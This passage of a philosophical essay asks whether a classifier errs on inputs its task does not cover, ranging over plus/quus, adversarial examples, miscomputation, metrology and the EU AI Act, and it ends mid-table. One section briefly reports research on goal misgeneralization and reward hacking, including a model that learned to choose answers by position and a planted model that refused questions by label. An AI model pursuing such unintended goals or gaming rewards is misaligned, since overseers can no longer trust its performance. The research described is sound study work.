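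Being disposed to give an answer doesn't make it correct, since people are also disposed to make mistakes when they add long columns of numbers. So it isn't enough to reply that the person was disposed to say 125 all along. This reply is even weaker for a neural network. If the network's dispositions set the standard, "6" again means "6, lion or badly written 8", and no label is ever wrong.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models, with the training data in place of a person's past sums. The models they tested were almost perfect at additions up to the longest length in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Many of the six remedies they examined improved results on longer sums, but none removed the collapse.

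Barman and colleagues think the plus/quus problem predicts the collapse. That seems wrong, because Kripke's argument isn't about performance. Even if a model added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly, some quus-like rule would fit those answers and still differ from addition at 1,001 digits. The collapse does show that a real system can match addition throughout training and depart from it soon afterwards.

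Nearly everyone would say the model makes an error when it gets a long sum wrong. Kripke's account of why 5 is wrong appeals to other people, who share a practice of adding and correct anyone who departs from it. That practice may well make 125 the right answer, but it is not part of the record of one person's past sums.

### A smiling face marked "SAD"

The digit labels have one obvious extension to new pictures, so it is easy to overlook the others. HappyFaces, a set of test pictures from Stuart Armstrong's company Aligned AI, has two. Each picture shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face carries the word "HAPPY" and every unsmiling face carries the word "SAD", so a classifier could learn to sort them by expression or by word. It must then label a smiling face marked "SAD".

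The labelled pictures cover two of the four combinations of face and word. Each of the other two could have either label, so four rules fit the pictures.

| A picture is "happy" if | Smile, "HAPPY" | No smile, "SAD" | Smile, "SAD" | No smile, "HAPPY" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the face smiles | happy | sad | happy | sad |
| the word is "HAPPY" | happy | sad | sad | happy |
| both | happy | sad | sad | sad |
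| either | happy | sad | happy | happy |

An ordinary network may well classify by the word, since it is more prominent than the expression. The label "sad" is wrong for the smiling face if the engineers wanted a program that recognizes emotions, but right if they wanted one that reads text. The pictures, the loss and the network are the same in both cases.

The benchmark therefore requires two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. An algorithm may also learn from unlabelled pictures, some of them mixed. The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers. An algorithm that finds only one rule and submits it twice scores 75% if all four combinations are equally common, because it is right every time on one question and half the time on the other.

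Once an algorithm has both classifiers, a person can choose between them by labelling a single mixed picture. One label is enough only because the algorithm has already discarded the other two rules. For example, labelling the smiling face marked "SAD" as sad fits both the second and third rows of the table. Engineers could instead crop the word out of every picture before training, but only if they already knew they wanted the classifier to go by the expression.

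*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) gives a similar example, a network that separates cats from dogs and fits both a rule about pointed and floppy ears and one about slitted and round pupils.

### Correct feedback and an unintended goal

The same thing happens with systems that act. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that receive correct feedback throughout training and then competently pursue an unintended goal. In the paper's account, two settings of a network's parameters do well on the training data but behave differently afterwards. Training may produce either one, depending on chance and on the method's inductive biases, which are its built-in tendencies to find some rules before others. Those biases help explain why a network learned a particular rule, but not which rule it should have learned.

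One example involves a language model called Gopher. Researchers gave it ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6 by asking for the value of each letter. Every sample had exactly two unknown letters. The model also handled expressions with one or three, but given 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The samples fit the rules "ask for any unknown values" and "ask at least one question first" equally well. The written instructions favoured the first rule, since they included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known.

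*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the best-known case. A program learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which it earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the program often missed it and ran to the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this example to explain the idea.

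CoinRun's designers wrote a rule for awarding points that anyone can apply to a new level, and under that rule running past the coin earns nothing. A digit recognizer's loss, by contrast, can't be calculated for a new picture until someone labels it. The points the CoinRun program received in training fit "reach the end" just as well as "reach the coin". So a training set-up can settle more than its examples do, but only because somebody wrote down what counts as success.

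Shah and colleagues call such feedback underspecified rather than incorrect. They distinguish between what the designers want, the scoring rule they write, and the goal that best describes the system's behaviour. Goal misgeneralization is a mismatch between the scoring rule and the behaviour. Without an intended goal to compare it with, running to the end would just be one way of generalizing. They also say that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are little evidence of how common it is.

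Later researchers have tried to prevent it by training on cases where the two goals conflict. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why rare cases may not be enough. Suppose a simulated mouse can score between 0 and 1 for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of levels. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 1 point in each of the other levels, or 0.01 on average across all levels. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average score can therefore produce a corner-seeking mouse.

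In one set of experiments, mice trained in the ordinary way headed for the corner of the maze until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training levels. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, it was enough to move the cheese off the dish in about 1% of levels. Concentrating training on levels where the mouse fell furthest short of the best possible score worked better, although this sometimes failed too. The method needs a reliable score for finding the cheese in those unusual levels, so someone must already have decided that the cheese is the goal.

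An algorithm from Aligned AI came close to doing without such a score. According to *CoinRun* (2023), it compared the training levels with levels where the coin had moved, in which it received no points, and arrived at two candidate goals. Fortune (2023) reported that it needed about 50 examples with the coin in different places. It still needed one more bit of information to identify the right goal. A version without that bit pursued the average of the two goals.

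Language models provide more recent examples. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every training label was true, and the model learned to choose by position. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues first taught a small model two patterns of behaviour. In one, the model answered questions marked "A" and refused those marked "B". In the other, it did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions marked "A". Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions marked "B" fell from 40% to zero. Because they had planted the failure themselves, the result is only evidence that a model can do well in training and fail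 completely elsewhere.

### A panda labelled as a gibbon

In all these cases the new input differs visibly from the training examples, but an adversarial example may not. It is an input that someone has altered to change a system's output, often too slightly for people to notice. In one case, a network labelled an altered photograph of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The photograph still seems to show a panda, and "panda" is one of the labels the network can give, so this looks like an error within the task.

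Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks respond to patterns that people can't see but that really do predict the label. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is a function f that turns a picture x into a number. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y × f(x)] > 0,

where E stands for the average over pictures. It is robust if it stays useful after an opponent has made the most damaging change δ from some permitted set of small changes:

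E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0.

Suppose f averages 0.2 for one class and −0.2 for the other, so the first average is 0.2. If an invisible change can shift f by 0.5 in either direction, the second average is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The feature is useful but not robust, because the change can make it point to the wrong class.

To test whether networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took small photographs in ten classes and picked a new class at random for each, say "cat" for a dog. They altered the dog photograph very slightly until an ordinary network labelled it a cat, then stored it with the label "cat", though a person would still see a dog. A new network trained only on these altered pictures correctly labelled 63.3% of unaltered test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original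 set.

In a second version, the new label depended on the old one, so that, for example, every dog was labeled a cat. What people could see in the pictures was consistently paired with the wrong class. The new network still got 43.7% of the ordinary photographs right, so the hidden patterns must carry real information about the labels.

On this account, the altered panda resembles the smiling face marked "SAD". Its visible shape goes with one label and its hidden pattern with another, although shape and pattern normally indicate the same label. The data don't support both rules equally, since people assigned the original labels by looking, and the network trained on hidden patterns still got over a third of the test photographs wrong. But ordinary training rewards any pattern that helps predict the labels, whether or not people can see it. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples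 are "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because people chose the standard of similarity that the network violates.

Others dispute how much this explains. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the hidden patterns are small parts of things people do recognize, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful enough to count as real features, since a network should be able to learn good general representations from real features alone. There are also adversarial examples that don't depend on predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples from which a new network could learn nothing that carried over to ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots of a particular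 network. These errors can't be excused on the grounds that the network found a rule in the data.

### Lens flares

A pattern can also predict something without belonging to the thing in the picture. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, adds a third kind of pattern, the artefact, to the usual division into signal and noise. A lens flare in a photograph is not noise, because it shows roughly where the light source is. But the camera's lens produced it, so nobody standing in the scene would have seen it. Some of the hidden patterns may likewise come from the way a network processes pictures. The odd label would then be a by-product of the network's normal working rather than a plain malfunction.

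In another of Buckner's examples, cycling through a forest in Germany reliably gave Buckner a migraine with a jagged blind spot when sunlight flickered through the trees. The blind spot was a perfect sign of that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest. One test is to intervene, since medicine could remove the blind spot without changing the trees.

People can't dismiss every pattern they fail to see, however. Some birds have an extra kind of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Buckner connects this with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word for things that are green before a certain time or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both the prediction that emeralds will be green afterwards and the prediction that they will be blue. W. V. Quine replied that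 evolution had shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive. A network didn't evolve this way, so the similarities it finds may be real ones that people miss, or artefacts.

Whether something is an artefact also depends on what people want from it. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, so they are part of the picture he wanted, though a viewer who mistakes one for a weapon firing has still misread the scene. Similarly, a network's response to a hidden pattern might be useful for predicting how proteins fold but a nuisance when labelling animals.

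Buckner goes further and says that adversarial images usually have no true label, because people make them only to get humans and machines to label them differently. This is plausible for images generated from scratch, such as the orange curve that a network labelled "volcano", but less plausible for the panda photograph. The camera was pointing at a panda, so "gibbon" is the wrong answer for someone who wants to know what animal was there, even if an artefact explains why the network gave it.

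### The leopard-print sofa

This kind of failure can occur with unaltered pictures. A blogger gave CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, a photograph of a leopard-print sofa, and it returned "jaguar". Unlike the lion, the sofa has a correct label available, since ImageNet has a class for studio couches.

Jaguars have large rings with small spots inside, leopards have smaller rings, and cheetahs have plain spots, so the coat is very useful to a network that must tell the three apart. Spotted sofas are so rare that ignoring shape barely reduces accuracy. If a training set contained 99 leopards and one spotted sofa, a rule that labeled every spotted thing a leopard would be wrong only 1% of the time.

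If a task consisted only of what the training data contained, no system could make an error on new data. Labeling a spotted sofa "jaguar" would not be an error if the training data included no spotted sofas, nor would reading a 6 in a new typeface as an 8 or getting a long sum wrong. Even an ordinary misread 8 would be excused, because almost every test picture differs from every training picture in at least one pixel. This is the strongest objection to the task-relative view, because this version of it can't distinguish labeling a lion as a 6 from misreading a 6, as the view was supposed to do.

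Similarity to the training examples doesn't determine what the task covers, because the smiling face marked "SAD" is similar to one group in expression and to the other in wording. Choosing the simplest rule that fits the examples doesn't help either. "Spots mean a big cat" is simpler than any rule about the shapes of cats and furniture, but it gives the wrong answer for the sofa. More examples would rule out some alternative rules, but someone would have to label them, and so decide whether a smiling face marked "SAD" counts as happy.

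A better reply is that the task is the rule the data were meant to teach. People collected handwritten digits to teach a program to read digits. A printed 6 is a digit, so labelling it 8 is an error, even if the collection contained no printed digits. "Jaguar" for the sofa and the wrong answers to long sums are errors for the same reason. Nobody needs to have thought of these cases in advance, just as a parent who uses apples to teach a child to count also means the child to be able to count pears.

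But "meant" refers to someone's intention. The HappyFaces pictures are for teaching emotion recognition if their makers wanted an emotion recognizer, and for teaching reading if they wanted a text reader. The defender can still count ordinary errors as errors only by appealing to people's intentions as well as the data.

That addition weakens the support for the premise that the task gives no correct answer for a lion. The training set contains no lions, but it contains no printed 6s either, and the task covers those. Whether it covers lions depends on what somebody wanted the recognizer to do with a picture that shows no digit. Someone could have used the same 60,000 pictures to build a machine meant to read digits and reject everything else, but forgotten to give it a way to reject a picture.

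## Whether designers or users set the task

If a recognizer's task depends on what somebody wanted it to do, we need to know whether the designer's or the user's wishes count. Suppose a park ranger wants a record of the animals that visit a waterhole. The ranger downloads a digit recognizer described as an "image classifier" and installs it in a wildlife camera without reading the documentation. When a lion comes to drink, the camera records a 6.

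Someone who calls this an error could mean that the recognizer malfunctioned, that its output was wrong for the ranger's purpose, or that the ranger made a mistake in choosing it. The recognizer did not malfunction, since it returned the digit with the highest score, as it would when reading a cheque in a bank. But the ranger wanted the name of an animal, so "6" was wrong and a digit recognizer was a bad choice. Even a good choice can give a wrong output, since a well-tested animal classifier might label a lion "hyena" in poor light.

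The argument from the task is strongest if "error" means malfunction. Its opponents can agree that nothing in the recognizer broke and still say the output was wrong. In the ranger's task, the correct answer for a lion is "lion", although the recognizer can't give it. So even someone who thinks errors are relative to a task has to choose between the task the makers trained the recognizer for and the one the ranger gave it.

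### Use plans

In *Produced to Use*, Houkes and Vermaas (2009) explain an artefact's function in terms of a use plan, a series of considered actions by which someone tries to reach a goal using objects. A plan for making coffee includes filling the filter and pouring in the water. A bank's plan for a digit recognizer might include photographing a cheque, cropping the image to the box with the amount, centring each digit and running the program.

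On their theory, a person is justified in saying that an object has a certain function, relative to a use plan, under three conditions. The person must believe that the object can do the job and that the plan works partly because it can. The person must have good grounds for these beliefs. And the person must either have told others about the plan and the beliefs, or have received the plan along with testimony that its designer holds those beliefs.

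A bank clerk who learned the plan from the recognizer's makers can meet all three conditions. The ranger has no grounds for believing that the program can name animals, so the ranger can't justifiably ascribe that function to it. The zoo, however, kept an old recognizer because it returned 6 for every lion. Its staff have seen the method work, and once they explain it to the keepers, they can justifiably say that detecting lions is a function of the recognizer.

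Designers and users therefore both help set the task. Houkes and Vermaas argue that designing is mainly working out a use plan and communicating it, so a user who invents a plan and teaches it to others is also a designer, even if the object stays the same. One of their examples is aspirin, which is a painkiller under a plan of occasional high doses and a blood thinner under a plan of daily low doses.

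Houkes and Vermaas call a use proper if it follows a plan that society has institutionalised, usually one from recognised designers. A use can be effective without being proper, as when someone opens a tin of paint with a screwdriver. The ranger's use of the recognizer is neither effective nor proper.

If a recognizer's function depends on the plan for using it, the premise that the task gives no correct answer for a lion is incomplete without a specified plan. The premise is plausible if the plan is to use the recognizer at a bank where clerks cut out every digit by hand, but false if the plan is to use it at the zoo.

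### Malfunction and misuse

Houkes and Vermaas published the paper in *Artefacts in Analytic Metaphysics* (2009), a journal issue they edited. In the same issue, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker defines a malfunction as an artefact's failure to perform an intended function that is physically possible, when a competent operator tries to use it for that function in the conditions it was designed for. Under this definition, a car that won't start because it has no petrol has not malfunctioned, and neither has a computer that a two-year-old can't operate. Baker also excludes perpetual motion machines, because nothing could do what their makers intend.

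By this definition, the recognizer in the wildlife camera did not malfunction but was innocently misused, because the ranger wasn't trying to read digits with it and nobody designed it for waterholes.

It is harder to say whether misreading a handwritten 8 is a malfunction. If the recognizer's function is to read every digit correctly, each misread digit is a malfunction, even if there are only 50 in 10,000. If its function is to read digits about as accurately as its makers promised, those 50 are not malfunctions. The second description is closer to how people treat such programs, since a bank wouldn't return a recognizer over a single 8. But under that description, ordinary misreadings are errors without being malfunctions, so the lion's label could also be an error even if the recognizer didn't malfunction.

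### Whether computers can miscompute

Philosophers of computing similarly disagree about miscomputation, which roughly means computing something incorrectly. In 1950 Alan Turing distinguished errors of functioning, such as a hardware fault, from errors of conclusion. In *Miscomputation* (2013), Fresco and Primiero developed this distinction into a more detailed classification and argued that malfunction is only one type of miscomputation. In *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (2025), Buda, Manganini and Primiero summarise the classification under four headings, which would apply to a digit recognizer roughly as follows.

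| Type | What goes wrong | Example for a digit recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | People misunderstand what others want or have designed. | The bank wanted letters read too, but the designer thought it wanted only digits. |
| Failure | A specification states the requirements badly, or an algorithm carries them out badly. | The specification leaves out the rejection of blank boxes. |
| Slip | The code breaks the rules of the programming language or has the wrong meaning. | A mistyped symbol makes the program return the digit with the lowest score. |
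| Operational malfunction | The hardware breaks down while the program is running. | A damaged memory chip changes one of the network's numbers. |

If a recognizer's job includes rejecting pictures without digits and its specification omits this, then labeling the lion a 6 results from a failure. If its job is only to read digits that a clerk has already checked, none of the failures in the table occurred when it labeled the lion. That case fits better under miscomputation due to incorrect usage, a category in an earlier list by the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini.

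Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that all these cases are either hardware problems or errors by the people who design, build, program or use a computer. If a user gives a working machine the wrong input, the fault is the user's. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, wrote that people had twice asked him whether his machine would give the right answers if someone entered the wrong figures, and that he could not understand the confusion behind the question.

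Hardware faults are harder for this view to explain. An AND gate is a circuit that gives a high output only if both its inputs are high. Suppose it works by adding two voltages and comparing the sum with a threshold. If damage makes the gate more sensitive, one high input may be enough, and the gate will compute OR instead. Dewhurst accepts that the gate is malfunctioning as a component but denies that it is miscomputing. In his view, to compute is to follow the rule built into the physical structure, and the damaged gate follows its new rule perfectly.

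Tucker's *How to Explain Miscomputation* (2018) had defended the opposite view. In his view, a system's internal structure determines what it is computing, while something outside it, such as a designer's intention, determines what it should be computing. The system miscomputes when the two differ. The damaged gate computes OR when it should compute AND, just as a child may be throwing broccoli across the room when he should be eating it.

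This disagreement is partly about how to use the word "computation". Dewhurst accepts that the mismatches Tucker describes explain what people usually call miscomputation, but wants to reserve "computation" for what a system actually does. On Dewhurst's usage, a properly working recognizer that misreads an 8 has not miscomputed either. So the view that nothing miscomputes doesn't set the lion's label apart from an ordinary misreading, and it leaves open whether the label is false.

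Tucker notes that if two people intend a device to compute different functions, it may miscompute by one person's standard but not the other's. So the recognizer might miscompute by the ranger's standard but not by its makers'.

However, users may not be able to give a thing any function they wish. Tucker reports Piccinini's view that using or intending a thing for a purpose gives it a function only if it, or a properly working thing of its kind, can perform that function. You can make a rock into a paperweight by using it as one, but you can't give it the function of running the video game *Minecraft*. By the same reasoning, the ranger can't give a digit recognizer the task of naming animals, because "lion" is not among its labels. The zoo's use meets the condition, because the zoo only needs the recognizer to return 6 for lions, which it already does.

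### Programs that learn from examples

Dewhurst's division into hardware problems and human errors doesn't fit trained networks well. When a recognizer misreads an 8, the hardware may be working properly, and nobody wrote the rule that gave the wrong answer. Buda and colleagues therefore treat a trained network as part of a system made up of the training examples, the program that learns from them, and the resulting model. The model has no specification of its own, because its function is whatever training produced.

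Buda and colleagues describe three types of error in machine learning systems. Errors of design are inconsistencies or gaps in the training examples or in the settings of the learning program. An error of prediction is a mismatch between the predicted label and the true one, and they regard some of these as inevitable. An error of justification is a right answer for a bad reason. In a well-known case, a program learned to distinguish wolves from dogs by looking for snow, because the wolves in its training pictures often stood in snow.

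A misread 8 is an error of prediction. Labeling a lion as a 6 fits the definition only if the lion's true label can be one that the classifier doesn't have, so the definition doesn't settle the dispute. The zoo's recognizer may still make errors of justification. If it returns 6 for lions because of the shape of their haunches, it gives the right answer for that zoo, but it might also return 6 for a curled-up snake.

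The verdict also depends on what the output is compared with. Buda and colleagues imagine a face classifier that is given a picture of a man whose features are associated with women in the training pictures. The label "female" would fit the pattern in the training data but be false, while "male" would be true but depart from the pattern. They say that either label can count as a miscomputation, depending on whether it is compared with the facts or with the training pattern. Since even a true label can be a miscomputation in this sense, the word can't simply mean a false output.

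Their more pragmatic notion of correctness takes account of users as well as designers. An artefact is correct in this sense when everyone's uses of it and demands on it converge, and people can change what counts as correct by finding new uses. Microsoft, for example, accepted one use of its software that nobody had planned for and rejected another. Tatsuo Horiuchi, a retired man in Japan, took up painting in 2000 with the drawing tools in Excel because he didn't want to pay for a graphics program. Excel's developers later promoted the practice and improved the tools. Also in 2000, Onel de Guzman used another feature of Microsoft's software to spread the ILOVEYOU virus, and the company responded by blocking such programs by default.

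Buda and colleagues conclude that an unforeseen use is not in itself a miscomputation. An artefact miscomputes, in the pragmatic sense, only when it allows a use that its specification explicitly forbids. By this definition the ranger's camera presumably does not miscompute, since few makers of digit recognizers would think to forbid photographs of animals. But if they added "not for photographs of animals" to the specification and left the program alone, the same output would become a miscomputation. The definition also seems to imply that the ILOVEYOU virus caused no miscomputation until a specification forbade it. This may be a reasonable way to decide which uses a maker should block, but it is a poor test of whether an output is wrong.

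In the doctoral thesis *Bias and Miscomputation*, Manganini (2025) gives a deeper reason to look beyond the designer. Manganini applies Kripke's puzzle about "plus" and "quus" to computers and concludes that existing theories of correctness can't determine which function a machine implements. Manganini proposes basing correctness on what the system's users require, insofar as their requirements converge in a particular context. In a bank, the recognizer's makers, the clerks and the customers all want it to read the amount that somebody wrote, so labelling an 8 as a 6 is clearly wrong. They would probably also agree that it shouldn't read an amount from a picture of a lion.

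The proposal's implications are less clear when people's requirements conflict. The ranger wants the names of animals and the makers want digits, and convergence gives no reason to prefer either. The puzzle may also arise again, since it applies to a record of users' requests as much as to a record of past sums.

### An overloaded kitchen scale

Measurement scientists have long distinguished error from malfunction. In its international vocabulary for the field, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines *measurement error* as "measured quantity value minus a reference quantity value" and warns against confusing it with a mistake. If a good scale shows 1,001 grams for a reference weight of 1,000 grams, its error is 1 gram, but nobody has made a mistake and the scale may not need repair.

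The JCGM vocabulary has a separate term, rated operating conditions, for the conditions that must hold for an instrument to perform as designed. They usually include a range for the quantity being measured. Suppose a kitchen scale is rated up to 5 kilograms, and someone puts a 6-kilogram pumpkin on it. If the scale shows 5.2 kilograms, its error is

5.2 − 6.0 = −0.8 kilograms.

The reading is wrong, but the scale isn't defective, because its makers never promised it could weigh such a pumpkin. The user chose the wrong scale. For the same reason, legal limits on an instrument's error often apply only under its rated conditions.

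Makers can still have obligations outside the rated range. A *limiting operating condition* is an extreme that an instrument must withstand without damage and still work properly when it returns to normal use. If the scale's limit is 8 kilograms and it gives wrong weights for flour after holding the pumpkin, it is defective. A recognizer with frozen parameters passes the equivalent test because labelling a lion doesn't change how it reads the next cheque.

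The scale can be wrong about a pumpkin even though nobody built it to weigh pumpkins, just as the coin tester is wrong when it accepts a slug. But the pumpkin has a weight, as a printed 6 has a correct label, so weighing it is more like showing a printed 6 to a recognizer trained on handwriting than like showing a lion to a digit recognizer.

The lion has no digit value to subtract from 6. Subtracting labels makes little sense even for an 8 labelled 6, although a bank could calculate an error in money, such as −200 dollars if the program reads an 800-dollar cheque as 600. The bank could not do this for a cheque with a lion in the amount box, because that cheque has no amount. An empty scale should read zero, but the digit 0 is not a correct label for an empty box. Many kitchen scales show a warning instead of a weight when overloaded, which is a simple reject option.

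Under the metrological definition, therefore, the lion's label has no error. A false rumour has none either, so this doesn't show that the label is correct.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to makers and users without settling what counts as an error. As adopted in 2024, it defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under their own name.

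The legal standard is therefore what the provider has said about the system, which may differ from what the engineers intended or what the training data contained. If the provider states in the instructions that the digit recognizer reads handwritten digits, the ranger's use falls outside its intended purpose. If the provider advertises that it can identify anything in a photograph, the ranger's use may well fall within that purpose, even though the training set contained only digits. Labeling the lion as a 6 would then be a failure to do what the provider had promised.

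The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A good example is a bank customer photographing a thumb or the kitchen table instead of a cheque. It is harder to foresee a ranger using a digit recognizer to record wildlife, unless the program has a vague name such as "image classifier".

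Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Someone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer would do this by using a digit recognizer's confidence scores on applicants' handwriting to decide whom to hire. This is similar to Houkes and Vermaas's theory, in which a user who gives a product a new purpose can take on the role of its designer. The wildlife camera is almost certainly not high-risk, so these duties wouldn't apply to it.

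Most of the high-risk rules are not yet in force. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, the EU delayed these obligations by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in one annex, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for the products covered by another. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026).

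A provider may have to guard against a use that everyone agrees is a misuse, much as ladder makers put a warning on the top step. But the fact that a misuse is foreseeable does not always make it the provider's fault, and it does not make the resulting output false.

### Errors that strike people as strange

Foreseeability also matters for moral blame. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) discuss errors that nobody could have been expected to foresee. They call an error strange if it both results from a change to the input that people wouldn't notice or would think irrelevant, and strikes people as radically wrong once they know the right answer. Their best-known example is an altered image of a panda that a network labelled "gibbon".

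Rathkopf and Heinrichs borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Paul Humphreys about a man called Roger, who is almost always right about whether a picture shows a cube. Once in a while, he calls a cube something like a hippopotamus. Such an answer would make us doubt his other judgements far more than an ordinary slip would. Rathkopf and Heinrichs infer that counting a system's errors is not enough to show how far we should rely on it. If a medical program is right in 990 of 1,000 cases and a cancer specialist in 950, the program's opinion isn't automatically better justified, because its ten errors may be of a kind no doctor would make.

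Humphreys suggests relying only on models whose answers are always within a set distance of the truth, measured by people's judgements of similarity. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that no amount of testing could prove that a model meets this standard, and that the rule might exclude models that are more accurate overall. The rule also revives the original dispute when applied to a digit recognizer without a reject option. If the standard covers every possible picture, the recognizer presumably fails it by labelling a single lion as a digit, but limiting the standard to pictures of digits means deciding beforehand that lions don't count.

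On most accounts of blame, people are culpable only if they were aware of the likely consequences of what they did, though ignorance is no excuse if they neglected something that would have informed them. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that with strange errors people have no such source of information to neglect, because no theory yet predicts what these errors will be or when they will occur. Developers can still be to blame for failing to test for ordinary errors, or for ignoring the fact that strange ones happen. Doctors and hospitals can be to blame for hiding that fact from patients. Several organisations usually contribute to a medical system, which may make it hard to hold any one of them responsible, so Rathkopf and Heinrichs recommend considering compensation that doesn't depend on assigning blame.

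Labelling a lion as a 6 doesn't meet their first condition, because putting a lion where a digit should be is not a subtle change. Anyone who knows that the program has only ten labels can predict that it will give the lion one of them, although not which one or with how much confidence. The ranger could have found this out by reading the documentation or trying the program on one photograph, so not knowing is a weak excuse. If the makers had advertised that the program could identify animals, they would bear most of the blame.

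## The same argument applied to human judgement and to language models

If the argument from the task works for a digit recognizer, it should also work for people. Evolution, upbringing and schooling prepare people for some questions and not for others. When someone gives a strange answer to an unfamiliar question, a defender can say they made no error because nothing prepared them for it. Psychologists have argued about versions of this defence for decades. A similar defence exists for language models, the programs behind chatbots, which engineers first train to predict the next word of a text.

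### A face in a cloud

People sometimes see a face in a cloud. Sperber (2005), in *Modularity and Relevance*, assumes that the brain has a mechanism for recognizing faces and distinguishes its actual domain from its proper domain. The actual domain is everything that sets the mechanism off, which includes masks and presumably some clouds. The proper domain is faces, because detecting them is the mechanism's function. The two domains are unlikely to match exactly because the mechanism has to rely on rough signs, such as two dark patches above a third.

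In *The cognitive foundations of cultural stability and diversity*, Sperber and Hirschfeld call anything that sets off a mechanism from outside its proper domain a false positive, so on their account the mechanism can be wrong about a cloud. Their examples include a piece of wood that looks like a snake and the hover fly, which is good food for many birds but has evolved stripes that set off their wasp detectors. A bird that leaves a hover fly alone for this reason loses a meal.

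These mechanisms are detectors, like the coin tester, so they should not respond to a cloud. A digit recognizer without a reject option must assign a digit to every input, so the cloud example doesn't settle whether labelling a lion as a 6 is an error.

The person looking at the cloud is usually not mistaken, even if the face detector is. Sperber describes a similar split in the Müller-Lyer illusion, where arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. Someone who has measured the lines knows they are equal but still sees them as unequal, because the visual mechanism has no access to that knowledge. A digit recognizer has no separate belief that could correct its label.

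A response outside the proper domain can also be right. Portraits trigger the face mechanism, and Sperber and Hirschfeld place them outside its proper domain, but someone who recognizes Queen Victoria in one has not made a mistake. Reading is a better example. Sperber notes that it is too recent for evolution to have produced a mechanism for it, and quotes the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's suggestion that part of the brain's system for recognizing objects adapts to letters as people learn to read.

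Evolution did not shape human vision to recognize handwritten digits. People still misread 6s, which would be impossible if evolution alone set the standard for error. That standard must therefore come partly from what people have learned and what they are trying to do.

Sperber thinks the whole mind consists of specialised mechanisms, but admits that most cognitive scientists disagree. Samuels's encyclopedia article *Modularity* (2026) describes the debate as widespread. Whichever side is right, the two terms apply to any mechanism that has a function and responds to rough signs.

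### A test for a rare disease

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began collecting problems that most people get wrong, many of them about probability, and other researchers added more. In one problem, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. What is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease?

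Suppose the test never misses a case. Among 1,000 people chosen at random, 1 has the disease and tests positive. About 50 of the 999 healthy people also test positive. The chance is therefore

1 / (1 + 50) ≈ 0.02, or 2%.

*Reason and Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Faucher, 1999) reports that when researchers put this problem to staff and students at Harvard Medical School, only 18% gave an answer close to 2%, and 45% said 95%. Those who said 95% had ignored how rare the disease is, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect.

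Cosmides and Tooby (1996), in *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*, suspected that people got the problem wrong because of how it presents its numbers. Our ancestors could observe that 5 of the last 20 hunts had succeeded, but not that today's hunt had a 25% chance of success. If evolution produced a mechanism for reasoning about chance, it should therefore work on counts of events and may fail on the probability of a single event.

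They compare such a mechanism to a calculator designed for decimal numbers. Given binary numbers, the calculator reads "10" as ten instead of two and produces what they call the "wrong" output, in quotation marks.

To test this, they gave different versions of the problem to groups of 25 Stanford students. In the main rewording, they described a random sample of 1,000 Americans, gave the rates as numbers of people, and asked how many of those who tested positive would have the disease.

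| Version of the problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 12% |
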